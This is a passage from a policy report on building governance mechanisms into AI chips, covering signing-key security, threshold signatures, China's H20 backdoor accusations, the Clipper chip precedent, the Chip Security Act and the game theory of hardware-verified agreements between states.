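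The key that signs firmware is more powerful than a licence key, which can only grant permission. Someone with the firmware key could sign a version that removes the licence check, copies the owner's data or accepts licences signed with a different key. The new firmware would still have to be installed, but owners have good reasons to install updates, and some proposals would force them to. Nvidia already has this power over its GPUs, which run only firmware it has signed. Sharing a licence key among several governments would therefore achieve little if the manufacturer could still change the firmware on its own.

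### How signers protect their keys

Signers usually keep important keys in a hardware security module, which produces signatures without revealing the key. An intruder in the signer's network might still get the module to sign something, so careful organisations require several employees to approve each request. These measures don't stop a signer from approving the wrong software by mistake, as Nvidia did in 2021 when it released a validly signed driver that lifted its mining limiter.

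Most organisations also arrange keys in a hierarchy. They keep a root key offline and use it only to certify working keys, which sign everyday releases. If someone steals a working key, the root key's holder can revoke the stolen key and certify a new one.

However, the revocation has to reach the chip, and the owner of a disconnected chip can block it. An issuer could include the latest revocation list in every licence, but a thief with the licence key would issue licences without it. Certifying each working key for only a limited range of licence numbers, such as the next 12 monthly licences, would make a stolen key useful for at most a year. Similarly, a chip that never receives the revocation of a stolen firmware key will keep accepting the thief's firmware. The version counters that block old releases don't help, because the thief can give a malicious release a higher number.

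*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also considers the opposite danger, that an attacker destroys every copy of the licence key and permanently disables the chips. It recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup could also be stolen. It also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips. If four million H100s were divided evenly among 100 keys, the theft of one key would affect 40,000 chips. That is still more than the 32,000 needed for the 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the earlier example, but the thief would have to get hold of those particular chips.

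A public log could expose misuse of a firmware key. The signer adds the hash of every release to a list that outsiders can copy, and the chip refuses firmware without proof that its hash is on the list. In Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for running AI requests, users' devices similarly send data only to servers running publicly logged software. A log makes it hard to give one customer a secret version, but it doesn't show what a release does. To check that, outsiders also need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the released file.

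### The 2022 theft from Nvidia

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and said it had taken about a terabyte of data. The group published employee credentials, source code and two of the company's code-signing certificates with their private keys. Within days, other attackers were using the keys to make malware look like Nvidia software.

Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. Windows still accepted some drivers signed with old certificates so that old hardware would keep working. An AI chip without a trusted clock couldn't enforce expiry dates, so they wouldn't protect it.

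These keys signed software for Windows, not GPU firmware. No public evidence showed that the group had obtained the keys that GPUs use to check their firmware, the secrets fused into individual chips, or the root key for attestation. The group also demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter from its cards' firmware, which suggests that the group could not sign firmware itself. This is only indirect evidence, since a thief might keep a more valuable key secret.

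Losing two keys did not compromise everything Nvidia signs, so the theft is mildly encouraging for key hierarchies. It is less encouraging about the security of chip companies in general, because the group relied mostly on stolen passwords and on tricking or bribing employees, which a state could also do.

### Three signatures out of five

No single thief, company or government can misuse a key that several parties have to use together. Suppose five governments each hold a signing key, and a chip stores the five matching public keys. The owner sends the chip's nonce to all five governments, and the chip renews its licence once it has valid signatures from any three.

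A, B and C can therefore authorise the chip even if D and E object. If A, B and C refuse, D and E cannot keep it running. In general, if a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *k* signers can authorise it and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. The last column below assumes that each signer is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Can authorise | Can block | Chance that a renewal fails |
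|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | Any two | Any four | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | Any four | Any two | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | All five | Any one | 1 in 20 |

Unanimity protects best against improper licences, since a thief would need all five keys. But it lets any one government stop every chip in the scheme by doing nothing. Even if every government acted in good faith, one renewal in 20 would fail on the first attempt.

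Governments don't act independently, so the membership matters as much as the threshold. If countries A, B and C are close allies, a three-of-five threshold gives them complete control, and D gains no protection by joining. D could insist on unanimity, but then A would depend on D's goodwill to keep its own data centres running.

Blocking new firmware has the opposite effect, because the chip keeps running under the old rules. A scheme could therefore use a low threshold for renewing licences and a high one for changing rules. For example, if renewing a licence took two of the five governments and changing a rule took four, any two could keep the chips running or veto a new restriction. But a thief would need only two keys to issue licences, and one government with a loyal partner could license chips that the other three wanted to stop.

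The parties could also use a threshold signature, in which each holds a share of one key and three of them jointly compute a single signature. The chip then needs only one public key, and the group can replace a member by issuing new shares without altering any chips. But former members would have to delete their old shares, because three who kept theirs could still sign together.

Ansari found no prototype of multi-party control over training runs. A working scheme would need a rule for signers that stop responding. If silence counts as refusal, a government whose service fails is counted as voting to stop the chips. If silence counts as consent, an attacker can get a government's consent by cutting its connection.

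### When a fixed algorithm weakens

Petrie's off-switch design builds its public keys permanently into the circuit so that nobody can substitute another key after manufacture. The method for checking signatures is also permanent, so if someone finds a way to forge them, every chip with that circuit becomes vulnerable and the maker cannot fix it with an update.

This risk became more concrete on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods. They did not name the affected algorithms, but they urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and rests on different mathematics.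 The affected algorithms are therefore probably among the older public-key methods. Petrie's main design uses one of those, the elliptic-curve signature scheme ECDSA, though ECDSA may not be affected.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. A chip maker could do the same for its servers, but not for circuits it had already sold. If governed chips first went on sale in mid-2028, as in the fastest schedule discussed earlier, and stayed useful for four years, their signature methods would have to remain secure until at least 2032.

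Choosing a newer algorithm would not remove the problem. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also weakened the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, one of which, ML-DSA, is for signatures. The company described no practical break but was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, but affected no production system.

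ML-DSA signatures are also much larger. At the lowest security level, each is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common version of ECDSA. If a chip had 10,000 security blocks and each received its own signature, one renewal would require about 24 megabytes of signatures per chip, or 2.4 terabytes for a site with 100,000 chips.

Signatures built only from hash functions rely on fewer mathematical assumptions, and US guidance already approves some of them for firmware. With the approved schemes, the signer must never use the same one-time key twice. Restoring an old backup could cause the signer to reuse a key, which could let someone forge a signature. This complicates Petrie's advice to keep several backups.

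A more cautious design would require two signatures made with unrelated methods, so that a forger would have to break both. The maker could also include spare public keys for other algorithms and a protected way to switch to them, but the owner would then also have to trust whoever can trigger the switch. According to Otto, the US National Security Agency stressed in its December advisory that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength, and told organisations to set priorities for equipment they cannot update. Such equipment would include an AI chip with a fixed licence check.

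### China's summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier.

The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. That wording follows the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). In another English version, quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the experts revealed that the chips already "have location tracking". The difference matters because only the second version says that the chips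 already contain the technology. Researchers had argued that such functions were feasible on Nvidia's hardware, but that is not evidence that the H20 contained them, and the notice identified no circuit, firmware or intercepted signal.

The state-linked social-media account Yuyuan Tantian went further, writing that Nvidia chips could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

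Nvidia denied on the day of the summons that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. It then published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in way to disable GPUs, which also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It rejects the comparison with "find my phone" features because those are optional software that the user controls.

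Some of Nvidia's arguments don't apply to the published licensing designs. Nvidia objects to controls that act without the user's knowledge and consent, but a licence could be fully disclosed. Nor can anyone send an offline chip a command to stop. A mechanism confined to data-centre AI chips would also leave out most of the equipment Nvidia lists. The argument about a single point of failure is stronger, because a licensing scheme would add a key whose loss or misuse could affect millions of chips, although Nvidia's firmware key already creates a similar risk.

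Nvidia's distinction between optional software and hardware traps has also become less clear, because newer cloud companies outside the United States will no longer be able to decline Fleet Intelligence. The software can't disable a GPU.

A denial is hard to prove when most of the firmware is closed. According to Chinascope, Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, thinks Nvidia's statement lacked technical evidence. Chinascope suggests that the company might have to open its documentation to outside auditors. The regulator had not offered technical evidence either. An audit could find a backdoor, but a clean result would cover only the chips and firmware versions that the auditors examined.

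The summons itself carried no penalty. Geopolitechs puts the likely fine for a company at no more than 500,000 yuan, and considers a formal cybersecurity review the greater threat. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, seven weeks after it began, and some Chinese infrastructure operators had to stop using its products.

By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging firms from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In November they reportedly told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. These steps show that fear of American control has commercial consequences, but they don't show how far officials believed the accusation, because China had other reasons to discourage purchases. It wanted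 customers for its own chip makers, and US officials had annoyed Chinese buyers by calling the H20 outdated.

American allies have had similar worries about other hardware. In March 2025 European politicians asked whether the United States could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon said the aircraft had no kill switch, but critics pointed out that they depend on American software updates and spare parts. An ally that bought licensed AI chips would face the same kind of dependence, and its licences would have an expiry date.

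### How the Clipper chip compares

The main precedent Nvidia cites is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of that key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

A Clipper chip attached a field to each call that identified the chip and carried the call's key in encrypted form. The receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a caller could get a fake field accepted in less than an hour by trying random ones. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the government couldn't decrypt it. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the scheme within a few years.

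Nvidia cites flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. Blaze's attack mainly helped users escape a control, so it is better evidence that owners can defeat badly designed mechanisms than that outsiders can exploit them. The central store of keys was a separate danger because anyone who copied both halves of a key could have listened to private calls.

A licence key threatens privacy less than Clipper's keys did, because it cannot decrypt anything, but it raises a similar political problem. The US government disclosed Clipper's access system and split the keys between two agencies, but both agencies belonged to the same government and the encryption algorithm was secret. Foreign buyers had no reason to think the arrangement protected them. Two signers from one government would do equally little to reassure a foreign buyer of AI chips.

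### Four separate fears

Critics use "kill switch" and "backdoor" for several different dangers, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

Some buyers object even when the seller fully discloses its control over the chips, because they do not want their data centres to depend on someone else's permission. Longer licences would help, because an ally whose renewals stopped would have more time to negotiate or find other chips. Licences stored in advance, or a signing key for the ally's own government, would also reduce the dependence. But the same measures would help a smuggler in that country, so an issuer that gave up leverage over the ally would also lose some leverage over diverted chips.

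Sharing the signing key does not address the separate worry of hidden access. The proposed safeguards are open designs, public firmware logs, and auditors who take sample chips apart. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* makes it a design goal that nobody can use the security blocks to stop legitimate work or secretly extract data. An owner can also keep chips off the internet, which blocks most remote commands but not a timer or a trigger hidden in ordinary data. The chipmaker may refuse to publish its design, and even with a published design, auditors still have no affordable way to show that every delivered chip matches it.

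Outsiders might steal a key, which is the danger Nvidia emphasises. Hardware security modules, shared control and separate keys for each batch all make this harder. A stolen licence key would mostly let owners run chips that ought to stop, while a stolen firmware key could also let an attacker spy on honest owners or shut down their chips. An attacker who wanted to cause a shutdown through the licensing system would instead destroy the keys or disable the service that issues licences. The safeguards against theft are standard practice, but a key that controls a substantial share of the world's AI computing power would be an unusually valuable target, and nobody has tested the safeguards on one.

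The remaining fear is that a legitimate government will abuse its authority. It could refuse licences to a newspaper, an opposition party or a company that displeased it, or threaten to disable an ally's chips during a trade dispute. Storing the key securely doesn't prevent this, because the person using it is authorised to do so. A company that holds the key may also have to obey its government. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew its request after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to sign the software.

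Laws could limit the grounds for refusing a licence, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal, during which the chips would keep running. Owners could record their applications in a public log, which would reveal any pattern of unanswered requests. Exempting small groups of chips would leave most citizens and organisations outside the system. These measures would work best in places with independent courts, where abuse is already least likely.

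Ansari considers the political objection more serious than the technical ones, because the power to disable other countries' chips would give its holder leverage that many states would find unacceptable. The main proposal for reassuring foreign buyers is to divide that power among independent jurisdictions, so that several countries would have to agree before it was used. Researchers have not designed this arrangement in detail. The group would also have to include governments that would refuse an improper request. The United States, which would have to persuade its chip makers to build the system, has little reason to give such governments a veto unless it gets something in return.

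## Export rules that require safeguards on chips

The United States can require safeguards on the chips it exports without other governments' agreement, because its export-control law already lets officials decide who may buy advanced AI chips and on what terms.

### Licence conditions and general duties

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to a restricted destination must apply to BIS, part of the Commerce Department. BIS can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. A condition might require a laboratory test before the chip leaves, or regular reports on its location for years afterwards. BIS could also require the chip to run firmware with a licence check, if such firmware existed.

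Anyone who breaks a condition breaks export law, and the civil fine can reach twice the value of the deal. For 2,400 chips at $30,000 each, the maximum would be $144 million. The threat of a fine is effective against Nvidia or a large cloud company, but much less effective against a shell company that can disappear after delivery.

A government can make a safeguard a condition of permission to export, which a seller accepts to reach a particular market, or require it on every exported chip, including chips going to allies. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office explains that new requirements for obtaining a licence don't count as federal "mandates" on business, because exporters have no presumption of getting one under current law. Requiring safeguards on every exported chip covers more chips, but it gives companies that never needed a licence a reason to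 oppose the rule.

### From the 2023 request to the 2026 licences

In its October 2023 request for comment, BIS took the first approach, offering to exempt chips whose hardware kept them from working together in large numbers. Its next major rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, let companies ship fairly freely to 18 close partners and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. Data-centre operators could import more if they won an approved status, which required physical security, cybersecurity and regular reporting. None of these exemptions depended on a feature of the chip. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

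The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices explore using "new and existing location verification features" on chips to keep them out of countries of concern. The recommendation created no obligation for exporters.

The terms for later sales to China were mostly commercial. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, the buyer needs procedures for screening its own customers, and the exporter can send China at most half as much computing power as it sells to US customers. The laboratory test confirms what the chip can do before it ships, but doesn't add any mechanism to the chip for controlling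 its use later.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department also authorised sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department said both companies had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish detailed terms.

Export licences are normally confidential, so one could contain a technical condition that outsiders have never seen. Congress can sometimes make licence information public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced that Mast had used a power in export-control law to publish application information about Nvidia's and AMD's licences for China.

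In November 2026, BIS widened the range of sales that need a licence. Exporters now need one to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using chips in other countries over the internet. The rule gives BIS more opportunities to attach conditions to sales to countries where it sees a higher risk of diversion.

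### What the Chip Security Act counts as a safeguard

The House version of the Chip Security Act of May 2025 would require makers such as Nvidia to include technology to verify a chip's location before exporting it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The definition of a "chip security mechanism" soon became broader, and an early draft filed with the House Rules Committee already included on-site audits.

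The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Bipartisan Bill Huizenga's Chip Security Act to Combat AI Chip Smuggling*. Its sponsors presented it as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan, as House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) records. In June the House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed a revised text for the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives four kinds of mechanism:

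- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the Commerce Department considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips;
- location checks in which a trusted server pings the chip, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that the department decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

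The second option, called "attestation" in the text, requires a company to certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. It would therefore suit an American cloud company with its own data centre abroad. This option is unrelated to remote attestation, in which the chip itself signs a statement.

The Commerce Department would choose among these options and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could require audits in one country and pings in another, or accept company statements from a few large firms. Congressional Budget Office staff read the March version similarly, saying it could require audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Neither version necessarily requires adding anything new to a chip.

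Huizenga also limits the first round of requirements to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. That would rule out most mechanisms in this field, since offline licences, trustworthy meters and flexHEGs all still need research. Under two other clauses, nothing in the Act directs the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (restricting a chip to a permitted area).

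These clauses specify what the Act does not direct the department to do, but they do not prohibit it from doing those things. A further clause preserves its other powers under export law. BIS might therefore still be able to make a licence check a condition of a particular sale, but officials could hardly claim that Congress had directed them to require one for every exported chip.

The duty covers chips for data centres but not ordinary CPUs or network switches, although some designs for limiting cluster size would put controls in switches. It also exempts chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. The duty would apply to a chip already abroad only if its owner moved it to another country or transferred it to someone else. The department could verify the location of chips that stay put and keep a record of them, but wouldn't have to.

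The Commerce Department could waive any of these requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing powers couldn't deal with competition from foreign chips outside the scheme, and give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative justification. The test is demanding as written, but the department itself would judge whether the facts met it.

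### Deadlines and the study of stronger mechanisms

The June text has a fast first stage and a slow second one. The dates below assume the Act becomes law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to require | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirements | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
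| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Decision to require stronger mechanisms, if the department wants to | Two years after that assessment | December 2030 |

The department would have 60 days between recommending mechanisms and proposing a rule, and another 95 days to consider comments and finish the rule. This schedule is tight for a new technical system, but manageable if the first rule relies on audits and existing software.

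The second stage matters more for hardware. The assessment must examine ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use", a phrase broad enough to include offline licensing. For each method, officials would have to estimate the effect on performance, the risk of adding new vulnerabilities, and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. The cost estimate would be especially useful because no reliable public one exists. The department would repeat the assessment every year for three years.

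However, the department "may" require stronger mechanisms after the assessment, but it does not have to. If it waited until December 2030 and chip makers then began changing their designs, the new hardware would go on sale between late 2031 and late 2034, based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to four years.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the March text with the original bill. The original set a deadline of 180 days for the first requirements and one year for the assessment of stronger mechanisms. It also said that the department "shall" require those mechanisms if it found them appropriate. The changes in wording are clear, but Rehman, who has no legal training, only suspects that industry pressure caused them. The June text goes further in the same direction. It says that the final rule "may" make companies report chips whose location they can't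 confirm, whereas the March text required the rule to do so.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for each visit. This is a real weakness, but the department could fix it by requiring surprise visits in the regulations. It would still need people to make them. Congressional Budget Office staff estimate that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, costing $12 million through 2031, to write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That list doesn't include inspections, so exporters or outside auditors would presumably do most of them.

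Exporters that meet the requirement might eventually get easier access to foreign markets, because both the first report and the later assessments must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. If controls were relaxed in this way, the mechanisms would also become a condition for permission to export, much as BIS proposed in 2023.

### Whether it entered the 2027 defence bill

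Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, which makes it a good bill to attach a disputed measure to. In July 2026 Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the other, the MATCH Act, would restrict chipmaking equipment. The Chinese government objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

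Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to a deal. He endorsed the three bills on 3 December, his first signal of support according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg.

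As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had not released the final defence bill. It was very likely to include the Chip Security Act, but the act was not yet law, and its final wording could differ from both the March and June texts. The act could also still be dropped. Another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, was removed from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

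### Industry's objections and Nvidia's private view

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill on 3 March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer rejected blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. SIA, CCIA and other trade associations also urged Congress to have experts at NIST, the US standards agency, evaluate the technology before requiring anything.

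SIA made its statement three weeks before the committee approved the amended bill. "Potentially infeasible" fairly describes some on-chip mechanisms, including most of the licensing and metering designs, but not an audit, which needs no technology on the chip. The objection to ping-based checks is mostly about scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The group complains that the associations want proof from a global deployment before they accept the law that would lead to one. But a prototype on a few machines whose owners cooperate doesn't show how often the checks would raise false alarms across millions of chips, or how well they would resist a smuggler.

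Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill and has designed computer chips, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that in technical discussions the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

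Foster's account is one side's memory of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass. It is still credible because it agrees with Nvidia's public statements about location software. But it is evidence only about tracking, since Nvidia's representatives could have thought location checks were easy and still believed that a secure operating licence was years away.

Industry is also divided. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies wrote to congressional leaders in favour of the bill, predicting that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales.

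CSET makes a reasonable proposal for resolving the dispute over feasibility. It recommends that regulators start with a flexible rule, under which each company tests its preferred form of location check, and decide after a trial period whether to mandate a particular one. The Chip Security Act would allow this, but a trial would be useful only if companies had to report their failures, and the June text makes that reporting optional.

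### Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds

On 30 November 2026, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its GPU-monitoring software. Martin reports that the company will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, and create a team to test the national-security risks of its products and customers.

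Nvidia can impose this requirement faster than Congress can pass a law, because customers depend on it for future chips and support. One supplier said it would gladly adopt the software if that helped its Malaysian customers get approval, so a company's own requirement can also become one of the conditions for approval. But Nvidia could change the policy at any time, and the policy covers only one class of customer. It would not cover a university or an ordinary company that bought its own servers, and smugglers have used universities.

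Nvidia would also run Fleet Intelligence, which checks Nvidia's own customers. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers for location checks. It also recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after resale. Fleet Intelligence takes most of its readings from software on the owner's computer, so the Commerce Department would have to decide whether it was secure enough to count as a mechanism under the Act.

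### Foster's plan for licences to operate

Foster wants to go beyond tracking. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence. In November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. According to Newsroom America, the bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

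The hardware this would require depends on where the check happens. If a cloud company or network operator did the checking, the chip would need only a reliable identity, but a smuggler could avoid the check by running chips on a private network. If the chip could not start without a licence, it would need at least new firmware, and the owner would have a strong incentive to attack the check. A chip could also run for months without a restart, so checking only at start-up would leave a gap that offline licensing closes.

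A start-up check would hinder the chip's functions, so the June text of the Chip Security Act would not direct the Commerce Department to require one. Foster would need a separate law to mandate it, and Congress would have to accept what Nvidia calls a kill switch.

### Hardware, software or inspection

| Measure | What it demands | New hardware needed? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
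| BIS's 2023 request | Limits on communication between chips, with protected keys | Yes | Request for ideas only |
| 2025 diffusion rule | Import caps, secure data centres, reporting | No | Abandoned before companies had to comply |
| 2026 rule on H200 sales to China | Laboratory tests, customer screening, volume limits | No | Licences considered case by case |
| Chip Security Act, first stage | Audits, company statements or location checks | No | Awaiting the final defence bill |
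| Chip Security Act, second stage | Whatever the Commerce Department selects after its assessment | Possibly | Optional, and years away |
| Nvidia's neocloud requirement | Monitoring software | No | Announced |
| Foster's plan | A licence check before a GPU can operate or connect | Firmware at least, if the chip does the checking | Not yet introduced |

A secure ping that requires no new hardware still depends on a signing key that the owner can't copy to another machine. Recent Nvidia chips already have such keys, so firmware might be enough for them. The check would then count as a hardware-enabled mechanism under O'Gara and colleagues' broad definition. For chips without usable keys, the Commerce Department would have to rely on audits or company statements.

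## Arguments for and against building governance into chips

The United States can use export law to require governance mechanisms in chips, but analysts disagree about whether it should. No government has yet relied on such a mechanism, so both sides base their arguments on strategic reasoning, formal models and the record of ordinary export controls.

### More precise than a sales ban

Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri make the main case for finer control in CNAS's December 2024 paper. US officials can't tell who holds a chip after export or how it is being used, so they restrict sales regardless of the buyer's purpose. These restrictions affect many harmless customers and give foreign firms a reason to remove American companies from their supply chains. With a location check or a cap on cluster size, BIS could let a university buy chips for medical research while making it harder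 to use them for frontier training.

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook applies this idea to an import quota. The January 2025 diffusion rule would have let buyers in many countries import about 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. The Playbook would lower that number in less trusted countries, but buyers there could still import up to 1,700 if the additional chips had a "High Security" certificate. The Trump administration abandoned the rule, but a later rule could use the same approach.

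CNAS also argues for enforcement after sale. A smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to a blacklist. If chips needed regular licence renewals, the smuggler would have to keep deceiving the issuer long after delivery. Expiring licences would also push owners to install security updates.

Chips with built-in governance benefit customers who would be refused ordinary chips, but only add a new dependence for customers who can already buy freely.

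### Promises between rivals

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues for using chips to verify agreements between hostile states. Each state might accept limits on AI development if it knew its rival was doing the same. But ordinary verification could reveal enough about each side's methods to help the other catch up, and the major powers would struggle to find an inspector they all trusted. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would replace the inspector and report only whether a state had complied. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, consider the device's advantages most distinctive in international governance.

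A simple game shows how reliable the device would have to be. Suppose each of two states values mutual restraint at 3, a mutual race at 1, racing alone at 4 and holding back alone at 0. Without verification, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. Now suppose the device exposes cheating with probability *p*, and the other state then starts racing too. A cheat can expect:

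4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

This is less than 3 if *p* is above one third, so even a mediocre device would deter cheating. But if racing alone were worth 10, *p* would have to exceed 78%. The more decisive a secret lead in AI would be, the better the hardware has to be.

These values are invented. The game assumes that the honest state learns of the cheating in time to respond, and that both states know *p*. If one state had secretly found a way to break the device, the other would hold back alone and get 0.

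Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games. Root finally adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and misaligned AI, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the example above, these risks would lower the value of racing alone. If that value fell below 3, neither state would want to cheat on a partner that was holding back, and each would need only reassurance that the other was doing so. This supports verification in general, but it doesn't show that the verification has to be inside a chip.

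The flexHEG proposal also suggests that a leading developer could run its model on sealed chips in a rival country. The rival could use the model privately but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer couldn't withdraw access later. This might make the rival less afraid of falling behind, but the chips' enclosure would have to protect the model from a state that needed to break into only one device.

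### Whether the options would be ready in time

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that governments could not improvise a way to pause AI training during a crisis, so they must build one beforehand. Under the flexHEG proposal, development would also start before anyone knows which agreement states will need. O'Gara and colleagues, who also favour flexible options, drew on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, enclosures and attempts to break them.

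Early research into hardware-enabled mechanisms is well justified because it is cheap compared with the chips it might govern. The case for relying on the resulting mechanisms is weaker because they may arrive too late. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that AI developers could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, but a mechanism that requires new chips would not be widespread until mid-2032 at the earliest if work on it started in December 2026.

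Ansari warns that governments can impose a mechanism on the whole industry only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips and large training runs still need concentrated computing. This leverage would erode by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. New silicon would therefore arrive too late in the pessimistic scenario, but with one to four years to spare in the optimistic one. These dates are one author's rough scenarios, so they can support urgency but not a precise schedule.

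### Lost sales and rival chip industries

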